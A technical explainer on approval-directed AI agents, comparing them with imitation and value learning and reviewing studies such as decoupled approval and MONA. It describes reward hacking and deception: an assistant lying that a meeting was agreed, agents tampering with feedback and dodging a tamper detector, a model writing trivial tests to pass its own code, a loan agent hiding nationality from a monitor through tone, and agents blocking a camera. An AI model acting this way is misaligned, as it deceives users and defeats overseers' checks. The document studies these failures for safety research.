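An agent can get a high rating by doing something its overseer approves of or by changing what the overseer will say. Suppose one colleague hasn't replied about Tuesday, and the scheduling assistant can either report this or claim that everyone has agreed. A user who knew the facts would rate the honest report 7 out of 10 and the lie 2, but a user who has been deceived will rate the lie 10. An agent that tries to maximise the rating it will receive later therefore tells the lie. An approval-directed agent uses the rating the user would give now, before any deception, so it makes the honest report.

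In 2018, the alignment researcher Abram Demski compared approval-direction to an earlier way of stopping a system from tampering with its own goal. A system that tries to maximise the output of a utility function can edit the function to output a huge number. An observation-utility agent avoids this by judging every plan with its current function. If that function gives a point for a Tuesday appointment, a plan to rewrite the function scores nothing, because it doesn't produce an appointment. An approval-directed agent similarly judges plans by what a person would currently approve of. The person would reject a plan to brainwash them, so the agent doesn't carry it out.

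The protection depends on how the engineer defines the rating. In one of Christiano's designs, Arthur learns from ratings that Hugh enters afterwards, and its predictions therefore depend on what it expects to do in the meantime. Suppose a deceived Hugh would rate the honest report 5 and the lie 10. If Arthur thinks it will lie with probability p, the expected ratings are:

- Honest report: 7(1 − p) + 5p = 7 − 2p
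- Lie: 2(1 − p) + 10p = 2 + 8p

The lie scores higher whenever p is above one half, so an agent that expects to lie has a reason to lie. The engineer can remove this circularity by defining approval as the rating Hugh would give if the action never happened. The honest report then scores 7 and the lie scores 2, whatever Arthur expects.

A proposed action could still distort Hugh's judgment as soon as he looks at it. Arbital warns that if people rate proposals during training, the system has an incentive to find ones that do this. An email draft, for example, could mislead the user checking it as easily as the colleague who would receive it.

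#### The stand-in for the overseer

In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, Steven Byrnes restates Demski's comparison and the two open problems mentioned earlier. One is that the agent's learned model of Hugh may rate plans differently than Hugh would. Any difference can affect which plan the agent chooses, and searching through more plans makes the agent more likely to find one that the model overrates.

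The stand-in may also not understand the plan. Byrnes imagines an AI system designing new nanotechnology that considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". Hugh has no idea what this means, so neither does an accurate copy of him. A person judging results from outside can at least see whether the device works, but a stand-in inside the agent's planning has to judge the idea before anyone has tried it. A commenter suggested rewarding the system for explanations that the stand-in can understand and use to repeat the experiments. This might work for concepts that the system can build up from familiar ones, but the stand-in would still have to reject any good plan that the system could not explain.

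Byrnes thinks human pride shows that something like approval-direction is possible in an intelligent mind. Suppose Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex wants Hugh's approval, but wouldn't pretend to be honest to get it, because he imagines Hugh being appalled by the plan. This example makes the idea more plausible, but people sometimes deceive those they admire. Another commenter asked what would correct the imagined approval if it diverged from what was good. Byrnes answered that the example was a case study and that he had no plan for building a safe system from it.

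### From TAMER to decoupled approval

Engineers had trained agents on human approval before Christiano described the general idea. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) traces the practice to TAMER, which W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2008. In TAMER, a person watches the agent and scores each action by how desirable it is overall. The agent then takes the action with the highest expected score. It doesn't add up future scores, because the person has already considered later consequences. Later versions with neural networks learned the Atari game *Bowling* and simple levels in a 3D version of Minecraft from less than 15 minutes of human feedback.

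These agents still have an incentive to tamper with the feedback if an action can do so before that action is rated. Suppose useful work deserves a rating of 1 and pressing a button deserves 0, but the button adds 10 to whatever rating arrives next. The agent receives 1 for working and 10 for pressing the button, so it learns to press the button.

Uesato and colleagues solve this by having the agent draw two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks the overseer about the other. They call this decoupled approval. If the agent presses the button 20 percent of the time, it adds an average of 2 to every rating, whichever action the question was about:

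- Average rating for work: 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3
- Average rating for pressing the button: 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2

Work is still rated one point higher, so training favours it. Uesato and colleagues prove that tampering does not change the average update of their policy-gradient algorithm if it adds the same amount to every action's rating. They admit that this assumption is probably too strong for many real settings. An action that raised only its own rating, for example by presenting a persuasive argument for itself, would violate it.

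Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples, including a large one behind a locked door. The world stores feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw. They counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10. An agent trained separately with secure rewards supplied the approval, so no human gave ratings.

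| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |
| Behavioural cloning, with secure demonstrations | 8% | 14.0 |

Most of the improvement came from using approval without planning ahead. The plain approval agent didn't seek out the blocks, but it threw them when they were on its way to the apples. Decoupling reduced tampering to the level of the agent with secure rewards, which had no reason to move the blocks and presumably moved them only by bumping into them. In response to the detector, the standard agent learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and it tampered without setting off the detector in 46 percent of episodes.

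The results come from only two training runs per agent, most of them roughly 100 million steps long, and the simulated overseer's ratings were always accurate. A human overseer would also find decoupled questions harder, because they concern actions the agent never took, and the overseer would have to imagine what the rejected email, for example, would have led to.

### MONA: foresight from the overseer

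The apple agents tampered mainly when an opportunity was within reach. A more capable agent could create one several steps in advance. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tries to remove the incentive for this kind of multi-step reward hacking. It treats Christiano's approval-directed agents as a similar conceptual target and turns that target into a training method.

At step i, ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action to maximise the reward now plus all the rewards that follow:

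rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

MONA replaces the later rewards with the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be:

immediate reward + approval.

The engineer cuts each recorded run into single steps, adds the overseer's approval to each one, and trains on each step separately. The agent can still learn a long plan, but only through steps that the overseer expects to help. It gains nothing from setting up a trick whose reward arrives later. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three environments, each with a different opportunity to cheat.

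#### Writing the tests that grade the code

The language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. The code's score depended on the share of tests it passed and counted ten times as much as the tests' score. The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. They told the model writing the code to be a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at these problems to have much left to learn.

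Suppose a thorough set of tests and a trivial one both earn a reward of 0.09, and the code that follows earns 0.6 with the thorough set and 1 with the trivial one. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the trivial tests because their total reward is 1.09, against 0.69 for the thorough ones. MONA trains the first step only on the 0.09 that either set earns, so the agent has no incentive to make the tests easier.

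The results matched this reasoning. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was given a list-sorting problem and wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list. Its solution returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent received less of the measured reward but did better on high-quality tests that neither agent had seen. However, MONA can't prevent cheating within one step. An agent could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer.

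#### Hiding nationality in a loan summary

In the second environment, the same model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected the applicant using only its summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers generated the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. The reward was 1 for a correct decision and −1 for an incorrect one, so the highest possible average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

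The MONA agent reached roughly this score. The ordinary agent exceeded it, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The ordinary agent had learned to describe English applicants more negatively than Welsh ones with the same finances, and then to base its decision on the tone of the description. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply and the MONA agent's did not.

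#### Blocking the camera

The remaining environment, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid in which the agent should push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent earns a point for each box and loses 0.01 for each step, so a second box is worth even a 20-step detour. The ordinary agent learned to block the camera with a box and then push both boxes into the hole.

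In data that Farquhar and colleagues released, an ordinary agent with a neural network cheated 91.5 percent of the time and did the task as intended 7.7 percent of the time. For MONA, the figures were 0 and 99.9 percent. However, the approval came from a policy that already did the task perfectly and as intended, and real overseers are rarely so well informed. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task reliably. Planning further ahead also made cheating more likely, but even with a lot of noise they could find a planning horizon that gave good performance without cheating.

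#### What happens when approval depends on results

An engineer might try to improve the overseer's judgment by showing the overseer what an action leads to. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task by passing each summary to an untrained copy of the model and using the result of the copy's decision as approval. The agent learned to influence the copy through the tone of the summary, and nationality affected the decisions again.

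They therefore recommend basing approval on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, without using its observed results. Approving only actions that would help with the overseer's own plan is safe but restrictive. They expect it will often be better to judge how useful an action would be to the agent, since judging a plan is easier than producing one. Using a stronger predictor can go wrong. For example, traders in a prediction market might notice that a summary hides someone's nationality and correctly bet that it will earn a high reward. In the extreme case, an overseer who plays out the whole task and reports the final reward has recreated ordinary reinforcement learning.

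Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the perfect approval with a learned version. Two classifiers estimated how likely an action was to lead to the intended behaviour or to cheating, and the reward was the difference between their estimates. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so it may have learned too little. An agent that usually fails at the task has few chances to cheat, so these pilot runs don't show whether a learned overseer would stop a competent agent from cheating.

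#### The cost in performance

MONA gives up good strategies that the overseer can't appreciate, along with the bad ones. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of the 37th move that the program AlphaGo made in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would not have approved of it beforehand, so MONA would have had difficulty learning it. In the loan task, however, all the reward MONA gave up came from using nationality, which nobody wanted.

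The researchers advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025, because people could still detect and fix most reward hacking. They thought it might become necessary for systems whose failures people could not reliably detect. An agent trained with MONA would still have an incentive to win approval for its present action, for example by giving a human rater a misleading explanation. It would also still tell users what they want to hear, because doing so takes only one step.

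### Imitating someone who deliberates before every action

If Arthur knows exactly what Hugh will say, it does what Hugh would tell it to do, and approval-direction is almost the same as imitation. Shah has described approval-direction as close to imitating an unusual human who deliberates before every action. In the appointment example, an agent imitating such a human would also offer eleven o'clock.

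An imitator and an approval-directed agent can behave differently when they are uncertain. In the bridge example, if Hugh knows whether the bridge is sound, he crosses 99 percent of the time, and an imitator that can't see what Hugh sees learns to cross equally often. An approval-directed agent with all-or-nothing ratings does no better, since it always takes the action Hugh is most likely to choose, which is to cross. If the ratings also reflect how bad a collapse would be, they give the agent information that Hugh's choices don't, and it takes the detour.

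Ratings can also help training. Behavioural cloning weights every recorded action equally, however little depends on it. Uesato and colleagues point out that an overseer can rate the options nearly equally when a choice hardly matters and very differently when it does, so the agent concentrates on the important choices. However, they add that cloning often gives a less noisy training signal and can help an agent find behaviour it would rarely discover by itself.

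An approval-directed agent can also do better than the person whose judgment it uses. Farquhar and colleagues prove this for a MONA agent whose approval measures how well things would go if an expert took over after the current action. Suppose the expert is a user who offers ten o'clock 70 percent of the time and eleven 30 percent of the time. If the user handles the rest of the conversation, offering ten leads to a result worth 0.7 and offering eleven leads to one worth 0.9. The user averages 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.76, and so does a perfect imitator. The MONA agent always offers eleven and gets 0.9. If the approval is accurate, the agent can never do worse than the expert.

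Searching for the action with the highest predicted rating carries a risk that imitation mostly avoids. Suppose the assistant can write a thousand different emails, and its model of Hugh mistakenly gives the highest rating to a terrible one that Hugh would almost never write. An approval-directed agent that compares all thousand will send that email every time, while a good imitator will hardly ever send it. The approval-directed agent therefore needs a more reliable model of Hugh than the imitator does, especially for actions unlike anything Hugh would do himself.

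### Whether such an agent has goals inside

Christiano meant approval-direction as an alternative to building agents that pursue goals, but Arthur may need goals to predict Hugh well. For example, it might run a calculation because the result will improve its prediction. This problem resembles Yudkowsky's worry about imitators, and Christiano considered it one of the most important questions about his proposal.

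He answered that the internal steps can be approval-directed too. Arthur would run the calculation because Hugh would rate running it highly. If Hugh's judgments are coherent, a series of steps he approves of should add up to behaviour he approves of. Christiano thought this might even work better than maximising approval of the final action. Suppose Hugh would mistakenly give a high rating to an email he doesn't understand. An agent that maximises his rating may find that email and send it. An agent whose search also needs his approval would not look for it, because Hugh would disapprove of a search for mistakes in his own ratings.

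This seems to lead to an infinite regress, since working out whether Hugh approves of a step takes more steps. Christiano replied that a goal-directed program would face the same regress if it had to check whether each step served its goal. Instead, it moves a number from one place in memory to another because that is its next instruction. An approval-directed agent could likewise follow simple rules that its designers or its training had selected because they led to approved behaviour.

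The harder problem is getting useful ratings for the internal steps. Christiano describes a function he wrote to choose between two methods for the next stage of an optimisation. He could instead have labelled some cases with the method he preferred, trained a model on them, and had it ask him for more labels when it was unsure. This would have worked because he understood the choice. Most steps inside a neural network are arithmetic that no overseer could rate as good or bad. Asking Hugh to rate them would only move his errors to steps he understands even less.

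Arbital also describes a less demanding arrangement, in which the internal steps do pursue a goal, but only that of producing an action Hugh would rate highly. Christiano did not expect this to cause serious trouble, because a mistake in the internal reasoning would have to do irreversible damage while choosing a single action, and if the reasoning led to a bad action, that action would get a low score. He considered one exception, extortion, in which an outsider somehow threatens part of the system into forgetting an important fact, but he did not take it very seriously.

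His argument assumes that the internal goal is limited to the present action, which training may not ensure. Christiano himself had warned that agents selected for getting high approval in tests might not seek approval in general, just as evolution did not make humans reliably maximise their number of descendants. He at first doubted that such selection could produce approval-directed agents at all, but later thought it probably could. Farquhar and colleagues concede a similar point about MONA, citing Richard Ngo's argument that a network trained to be short-sighted may still learn to plan. MONA removes a reward for long-term scheming but doesn't guarantee that the agent won't scheme for other reasons.

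In one experiment, MONA training in Camera Dropbox started with an agent that always blocked the camera. The agent unlearned this behaviour about as quickly as a new agent learned the task, so the method can correct a bad strategy as well as avoid teaching one. But this agent cheated openly throughout its early training, so the approval signal could correct it. An agent with a hidden goal that behaved well during training would have received high ratings from the start.

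## How to tell which of the three a system is

Engineers can find out what data a trained system learned from, what training adjusted and how the finished system picks an action, even though they usually can't see what goals it has. Four questions about these three things are enough to classify most systems, or to show that a system combines two approaches.

### Four questions

| Question | Behavioural cloner | Approval-directed agent | Narrow value learner |
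| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What does training fit? | Actions | Ratings of actions | A reward function |
| How does the system choose an action? | It samples from learned probabilities | It takes the action with the highest predicted rating | It plans for the highest reward |
| Who does the looking ahead? | The demonstrator, while making the records | The overseer, while rating | The system |
| What stays fixed when circumstances change? | The demonstrator's habits | The overseer's way of judging | What the person cares about |

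You can rarely tell which of the three a system is from its training data alone, because an engineer can use the same emails or comparisons to train a policy directly or to fit a reward function.

A system's name can also mislead. In *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of his book on reinforcement learning from human feedback, Lambert points out that "value" means a numerical estimate of future reward in reinforcement learning, but a moral or ethical principle in discussions of alignment. A chess program that estimates its chance of winning has learned values in the numerical sense, but it isn't a value learner in the sense used here.

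How a system chooses its actions also affects how much harm its errors do. In a comment on Arbital, Ryan Carey suggested that a vague understanding of people may be enough to keep a system safe if it samples from roughly human actions. He suggested that it would not be enough if the system searches for the highest score, as in the example of the one terrible email among a thousand.

Even a narrow value learner relies on the user to decide which subgoals are worth pursuing, though it can find routes to them that the user would have missed.

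### One appointment, three systems

Suppose the scheduling assistant's user has to travel to meetings, and the records show which of two slots the user chose on many occasions. The engineer assumes that the reward for a slot depends on the travel time and on whether it clashes with something else:

reward = −w₁ × (travel minutes / 10) − w₂ × (1 if there is a clash, otherwise 0)

The engineer also assumes the logistic model of choice described earlier. The user picks a 10-minute journey over a 30-minute one in 88 percent of cases. The two rewards differ by 2w₁, so

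1 / (1 + exp(−2w₁)) = 0.88, which makes w₁ about 1.

The user picks a 30-minute journey without a clash over a 10-minute journey with one in 73 percent of cases. These rewards are −3 and −1 − w₂, so

1 / (1 + exp(−(w₂ − 2))) = 0.73, which makes w₂ about 3.

In other words, avoiding a clash is worth 30 minutes of travel to this user. Three new slots then come up:

| Slot | Travel | Clash | Reward |
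| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 20 minutes | No | −2 |
| Q | None | Yes | −3 |
| S | 5 minutes | No | −0.5 |

The value learner takes S, which has the highest reward.

Suppose the engineer trains a cloner on the same records. Its policy gives each slot a probability proportional to the exponential of a score, which is a weighted sum of travel time and clashes. This policy has the same form as the model of the user, so training fits the same likelihood and finds the same weights, 1 and 3. The two systems differ only in how they use those weights. The cloner samples from its policy, so it offers P 17 percent of the time, Q 6 percent and S 77 percent, for an expected reward of −0.91. If the model of the user is right, the user's own choices would have the same expected reward as the cloner's, slightly lower than the value learner's.

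The gap between the cloner and the value learner depends partly on the temperature, a number that engineers often divide the scores by before sampling and can change after training. At a temperature of 0.7, the cloner offers S 87 percent of the time. At 0.01, it practically always offers S, so its choice matches the value learner's.

An approval-directed agent's choice depends on what its overseer knows. Suppose the overseer doesn't realise that S is nearby, and would rate P 0.8, Q 0.3 and S 0.6. The agent takes P, even if it has a map. Once somebody tells the overseer where S is, the overseer rates S 0.9 and the agent takes it.

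#### After the roadworks

Roadworks then increase the journey to S from 5 minutes to 45, and the reward for S falls to −4.5. The value learner recalculates with the same weights and offers P instead. If its map still had the old travel time, it would keep offering S.

The cloner's behaviour depends on its inputs. Suppose the three slots recur every week, and the engineer has trained another cloner whose only input is the slots' names. Its probabilities for the slots stay the same, because the names haven't changed. A cloner that also receives travel times shifts most of its probability to P.

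| System | Choice after the roadworks | Expected reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value learner with current travel times | P | −2 |
| Cloner that sees travel times | P 69%, Q 25%, S 6% | −2.40 |
| Cloner that sees slot names | P 17%, Q 6%, S 77% | −3.98 |
| Approval-directed agent whose overseer knows about the roadworks | P | −2 |
| Approval-directed agent whose overseer doesn't | S | −4.5 |

A system that adapts to new circumstances isn't necessarily a value learner, because a cloner with the right inputs can also adapt fairly well. The approval-directed agent with the uninformed overseer does worst because it always takes the highest-rated slot, while the name-only cloner sometimes avoids S by chance.

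#### When a later meeting depends on the choice

With one appointment, planning only requires picking the largest number. Suppose instead that the roadworks haven't started and the user has another meeting afterwards. Taking S would leave an hour's journey to that meeting, worth −6, while taking P or Q would leave a 10-minute journey, worth −1. The totals are −6.5 for S, −3 for P and −4 for Q, so the value learner takes P.

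A cloner trained on single appointments still offers S 77 percent of the time. It could learn to offer P if the records included pairs of meetings, but only because the user had thought about the second meeting when making those choices. The approval-directed agent offers P if the overseer thinks of the second meeting while rating.

#### When all three coincide

All three systems take S in the original task if these conditions hold:

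- The cloner takes its most likely action, or the user is so consistent that sampling makes little difference. If both weights were three times as large, the cloner would offer S 99 percent of the time.
- The user's most frequent choice is also the best one by the learned reward, which rules out systematic mistakes.
- The overseer knows the relevant facts and ranks S first.
- Travel times are the same as in the records, or every system gets the new ones.
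- Nothing later depends on the choice, or the user and the overseer have both taken it into account.

Under these conditions, watching the assistant work can't show which kind of system it is. An engineer has to look at how it was built, or change one of the conditions and see how the assistant behaves.

### Classifying language-model training

The four questions are harder to apply to language models because an "action" can be a token (a word or part of a word), a whole reply, or one step in a long task. The answers can depend on which of these is treated as the action.

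#### Supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to make each token of those answers more probable. The model is fitted to the writers' actions and generates text by sampling from the probabilities it learned. Any planning ahead was done by the people who wrote the answers. When circumstances change, the model keeps the writing habits it learned. Supervised fine-tuning therefore resembles behavioural cloning, and *Self-Rewarding PPO* (2025) describes it the same way.

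#### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes three main steps in this method, known as RLHF. First, developers collect people's judgments of the model's replies, often by asking which of two is better. Next, they fit a reward model to predict these judgments. Then they use reinforcement learning to raise the predicted reward of the model's replies, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

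Despite its name, the reward model measures approval. Casper and colleagues stress that what people approved of may differ from what was good. They describe a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to move between the camera and the object instead, which looked the same to raters who saw only flat images. The overseer who doesn't know that S is nearby also rates an action without an important fact, but that error only hides a good option, whereas the robot's training exploited the raters' error.

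Raters also do most of the looking ahead. A rater who reads a reply about a medical symptom has to consider what might happen if someone followed the advice. But training accounts for effects within the reply, since it can make an early token more likely because of the sentence it leads to.

The penalty brings in an element of cloning. If training works perfectly, the probability of each reply y is

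π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β),

where π₀ is the starting model, r is the predicted reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model offers P, Q and S equally often, and the reward model has learned their rewards correctly. With β at 1, RLHF produces shares of 17, 6 and 77 percent, exactly like the cloner. With β at 0.5, the share of S rises to 95 percent. As β approaches zero, the model always offers S. If the starting model is itself the product of supervised fine-tuning, a strong penalty also preserves much of what it copied from the demonstrators.

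RLHF is therefore a mixture. Training resembles approval-direction, but the finished model normally runs without the reward model and samples its replies, as a cloner does. If raters change their minds after training, the model doesn't change until somebody trains it again.

RLHF can move towards value learning depending on how much behaviour is scored as one action. If a model carries out a fifty-step task and gets one score at the end, training credits that score to all the earlier steps. The system then learns to plan ahead itself, which MONA is designed to prevent.

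#### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the same comparisons but doesn't train a separate reward model. It treats β × log(π(y) / π₀(y)) as the reward for a reply. A reply scores well if training has made it more likely than it was at the start. The loss for each comparison is

−log σ(β log(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected))),

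where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), the logistic function.

For example, a starting model might offer the 10-minute and 30-minute journeys equally often. Since the user prefers the shorter one 88 percent of the time, the best-fitting difference in reward is 2. With β at 1, the trained model offers the shorter journey 88 percent of the time. With β at 0.5, the log odds of offering the shorter journey have to be 4 to produce the same difference in reward, so the model offers it 98 percent of the time. RLHF with the same β would give the same result.

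DPO is also a mixture. Its data record approval, but it trains only a policy, and the reward is just an interpretation of that policy's probabilities.

#### Other combinations

In best-of-N selection, a language model writes several replies and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. A cloner can supply the options and an approval model can choose between them, but this can make the results worse if the approval model is wrong. Suppose the engineer draws 16 suggestions from the scheduling cloner and has the overseer who doesn't realise that S is nearby choose between them. P will be among the 16 about 95 percent of the time, and the system will choose it whenever it appears, so the expected reward falls from −0.91 to about −1.9.

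Developers can also infer a reward from demonstrations and train a policy on it. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a survey, describes a version that learns the reward and the policy together. It alternates between improving each of them, looking for the reward whose optimal policy makes the demonstrations most probable. The survey argues that such a policy can make goal-directed decisions in states that the demonstrations don't cover. In the roadworks example, this works only if the reward depends on travel time and not on the name of the slot.

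| Method | What training fits | How the finished system chooses | Classification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Written answers | Samples | Behavioural cloning |
| RLHF | Judgments, through a reward model | Samples | Mixture of approval and cloning |
| DPO | Comparisons, directly | Samples | Mixture of approval and cloning |
| Best-of-N with an approval model | Answers for the writer, judgments for the scorer | Takes the highest-rated sample | Mixture of approval and cloning |
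| Reward inferred from demonstrations, then reinforcement learning | A reward that explains the answers | Samples | Mixture of value learning and cloning |

Reinforcement learning against an automatic check, such as a set of tests for a program, doesn't belong in any of these rows. The developer writes the check, so the system learns to pass it and learns nothing directly about what a user wants. Developers often add this stage after supervised fine-tuning, and the classification then applies only to the supervised stage.

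### Whether fine-tuned models already contain a reward

Several recent papers argue that supervised fine-tuning does more than imitate. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) proves that the fine-tuning loss is a special case of inverse Q-learning, a form of inverse reinforcement learning. It concludes that a fine-tuned model contains an implicit reward for every token.

The scheduling cloner is the simplest example. The logarithms of its probabilities are −1.77 for P, −2.77 for Q and −0.27 for S. Each is the slot's reward plus 0.23, so anyone who can read the probabilities can recover the rewards up to an additive constant. A system that maximised these recovered rewards would always offer S, for a reward of −0.5, while the cloner averages −0.91.

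For longer text, the log-probability also includes expectations about what comes next:

log π(a | s) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the text so far, a is the next token, s′ is the text with that token added, and V measures the reward still available from a given point in the text. As in potential-based shaping, the V terms cancel over a complete reply, except the one at the start, so log-probabilities can be used in place of the reward.

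#### Recovering the reward

In practice, log-probabilities make a poor reward because they are never positive. If every token scored −1, a 10-token reply would beat a 50-token one whatever they contained. Li and colleagues therefore subtract the log-probability that the model gave the same token halfway through fine-tuning:

reward = log π(final model) − log π(halfway model)

This method rewards tokens that became more likely during the second half of fine-tuning. In one example, a correct calculation of overtime pay was changed to multiply by 2.2 instead of 1.2. The wrong digit received a low reward, while the rewards for most other tokens hardly changed.

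They fine-tuned four base models on 100,000 demonstrations, then trained each with reinforcement learning on the recovered reward, using the same prompts. GPT-4o compared the results with the fine-tuned model's answers. A score of 50 percent would mean no improvement. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, the results were:

| Base model | Recovered reward | Without subtracting the halfway model |
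| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 62.5% | 46.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 55.2% | 44.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.7% | 40.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 58.9% | 48.1% |

Across the three sets of prompts scored this way, the full method won 55 to 67 percent of comparisons. Without the subtraction, it won 40 to 51 percent, so the raw log-probabilities usually made the model worse. The demonstrations seem to hold information that ordinary fine-tuning leaves unused, but recovering it required the subtraction, which the equivalence proof doesn't provide.

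Li and colleagues also prove that maximising the recovered reward improves the true reward if the two are close enough. The guaranteed gain in true reward is the gain in recovered reward minus 2H times the largest error on any token, where H is the maximum length in tokens. If H is 500 and the largest error is 0.01, this subtracts 10, so the guarantee is useful only when the recovered reward is extremely accurate.

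#### A second route to the same claim

In *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) conclude that supervised fine-tuning and DPO search the same set of matched policies and rewards. They start by aiming to match the demonstrators' behaviour while staying close to the base model. They derive the usual fine-tuning loss when they measure mismatch by total variation, and other losses when they use other measures.

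In the derivation, the term that should keep the model close to the base model becomes a constant and has no effect on training. The proposed remedy is a lower learning rate, which in one test raised the win rate after a later round of DPO from 15.6 to 21.5 percent. This result is useful to developers but supports the theory only weakly, since smaller training steps can help for many other reasons.

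#### What the implicit reward leaves out

These results don't make a cloner a value learner. Ho and Ermon showed that a sufficiently flexible reward can encode any pattern of behaviour. Even the cloner that sees only slot names has an implicit reward, which always ranks S highest. A system that maximised that reward after the roadworks would earn −4.5, which is worse than the −3.98 the cloner gets by sampling.

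Changes in the world create a further difficulty. Wang and colleagues show that a fine-tuned model's raw scores for the next token correspond to Q-values, which combine the reward for an action with the reward expected afterwards. If the consequences of an action change, its Q-value is out of date even if the person's goals are the same. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, notes that one proof that a reward can be recovered from a model's scores assumes that the demonstrations are nearly optimal and that each token has a predictable result. The second assumption holds when a model is only writing text, because adding a token to a sentence always produces the same longer sentence, but it fails when an assistant sends the sentence to a client and waits for an answer.

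An implicit reward can also favour bland writing. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) examines rewarding a model for each token's log-probability under a specialist model fine-tuned on good examples. This reward is biased towards trivial text because the most predictable continuation scores best. The paper's remedy uses the difference between the specialist and a generalist model. Like Li and colleagues' use of the halfway model, it rewards what the extra training changed.

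#### Learning an explicit reward instead

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) learns a reward that people can inspect. The reward depends on eight features of a reply, including length, topics, and how helpful and harmless another model judges it to be. A simple classifier learns to use these features and their combinations to tell the demonstrations from the model's own replies. The reward is the logarithm of the classifier's probability that a reply is a demonstration.

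Despite the title, GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations in the main experiment, with separate sets for adults and children. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and another model judged its replies against those of the untrained version. These are the shares of comparisons it won, leaving out ties:

| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 79.0% | 57.9% |
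| Learned reward without fine-tuning | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| Fine-tuning, then the learned reward | 85.8% | 65.5% |

Cloning was better than the learned reward when demonstrations were plentiful, and worse when they were scarce. This fits the idea that learning a reward with few features takes less data than learning a policy. The combination did best in both cases, though with 500 demonstrations it was hardly better than the reward alone.

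Simply maximising the helpfulness and harmlessness scores after fine-tuning reduced the win rate from 79.0 to 73.8 percent. Unlike the scores, the demonstrations evidently contained information about how to balance the features.

Wiliński and colleagues retrain the classifier as the model improves. If the model's replies came to have the same features as the demonstrations, the classifier could no longer tell them apart. Every reply would then get the same reward, leaving training nothing to improve, so in this form the method is imitation with a visible reward. The researchers also used a fixed version of the reward to pick the best of 16 replies from a different model, which is closer to how a value learner chooses. The selected reply beat a random alternative in 58.2 percent of comparisons. They suspect the benefit was modest because the 16 replies were too similar.

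### Why reinforcement learning still helps

If a policy already contains a reward, it isn't obvious why developers should train a separate reward model and then use it to improve the policy. The reward model learns from the same comparisons, so it can't add any information about what people prefer. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that RLHF and direct training on the comparisons end with the same policy under ideal conditions, where the reward model can represent exactly the rewards implied by the available policies and all training finds the best solution. The paper proves a similar result for RLHF and DPO.

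They then tested whether this holds in practice by training language models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise online posts. For offline training, they applied DPO to a fixed set of human comparisons. For online training, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons. They then sampled 25 summaries of each post from the language model, ranked them with the reward model, and applied DPO to the best and worst. Both methods used the same optimiser, optimiser settings and starting model, but online training still won by 10 to 12 percentage points, with GPT-4o as the judge.

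Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations:

- Extra samples might make the policy easier to train. But nearly tripling the amount of online training data barely improved the results.
- Reward models might benefit more from varied data. But online training still improved on an offline DPO model when all the training comparisons came from one policy.
- Reward models might generalise better to unfamiliar replies. They did, but they were also more accurate on familiar ones, so this left the cause unexplained.

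#### Judging can be simpler than writing

One explanation is that a good summary is easier to recognise than to write, so a reward model can learn a fairly simple rule from limited data. Reinforcement learning then searches only for policies that do well by that rule, which is a smaller set than direct training searches.

For example, a day with ten meetings has 3,628,800 possible orders, and finding the one with the least travel can be hard. Scoring a proposed order takes only two weights, one for travel and one for clashes. An assistant might learn these weights from a few hundred choices and then search for a good order, whereas a cloner would have to learn the results of such searches from examples. With only one appointment, a formula turns the rewards directly into probabilities, so the reward and the policy are equally simple.

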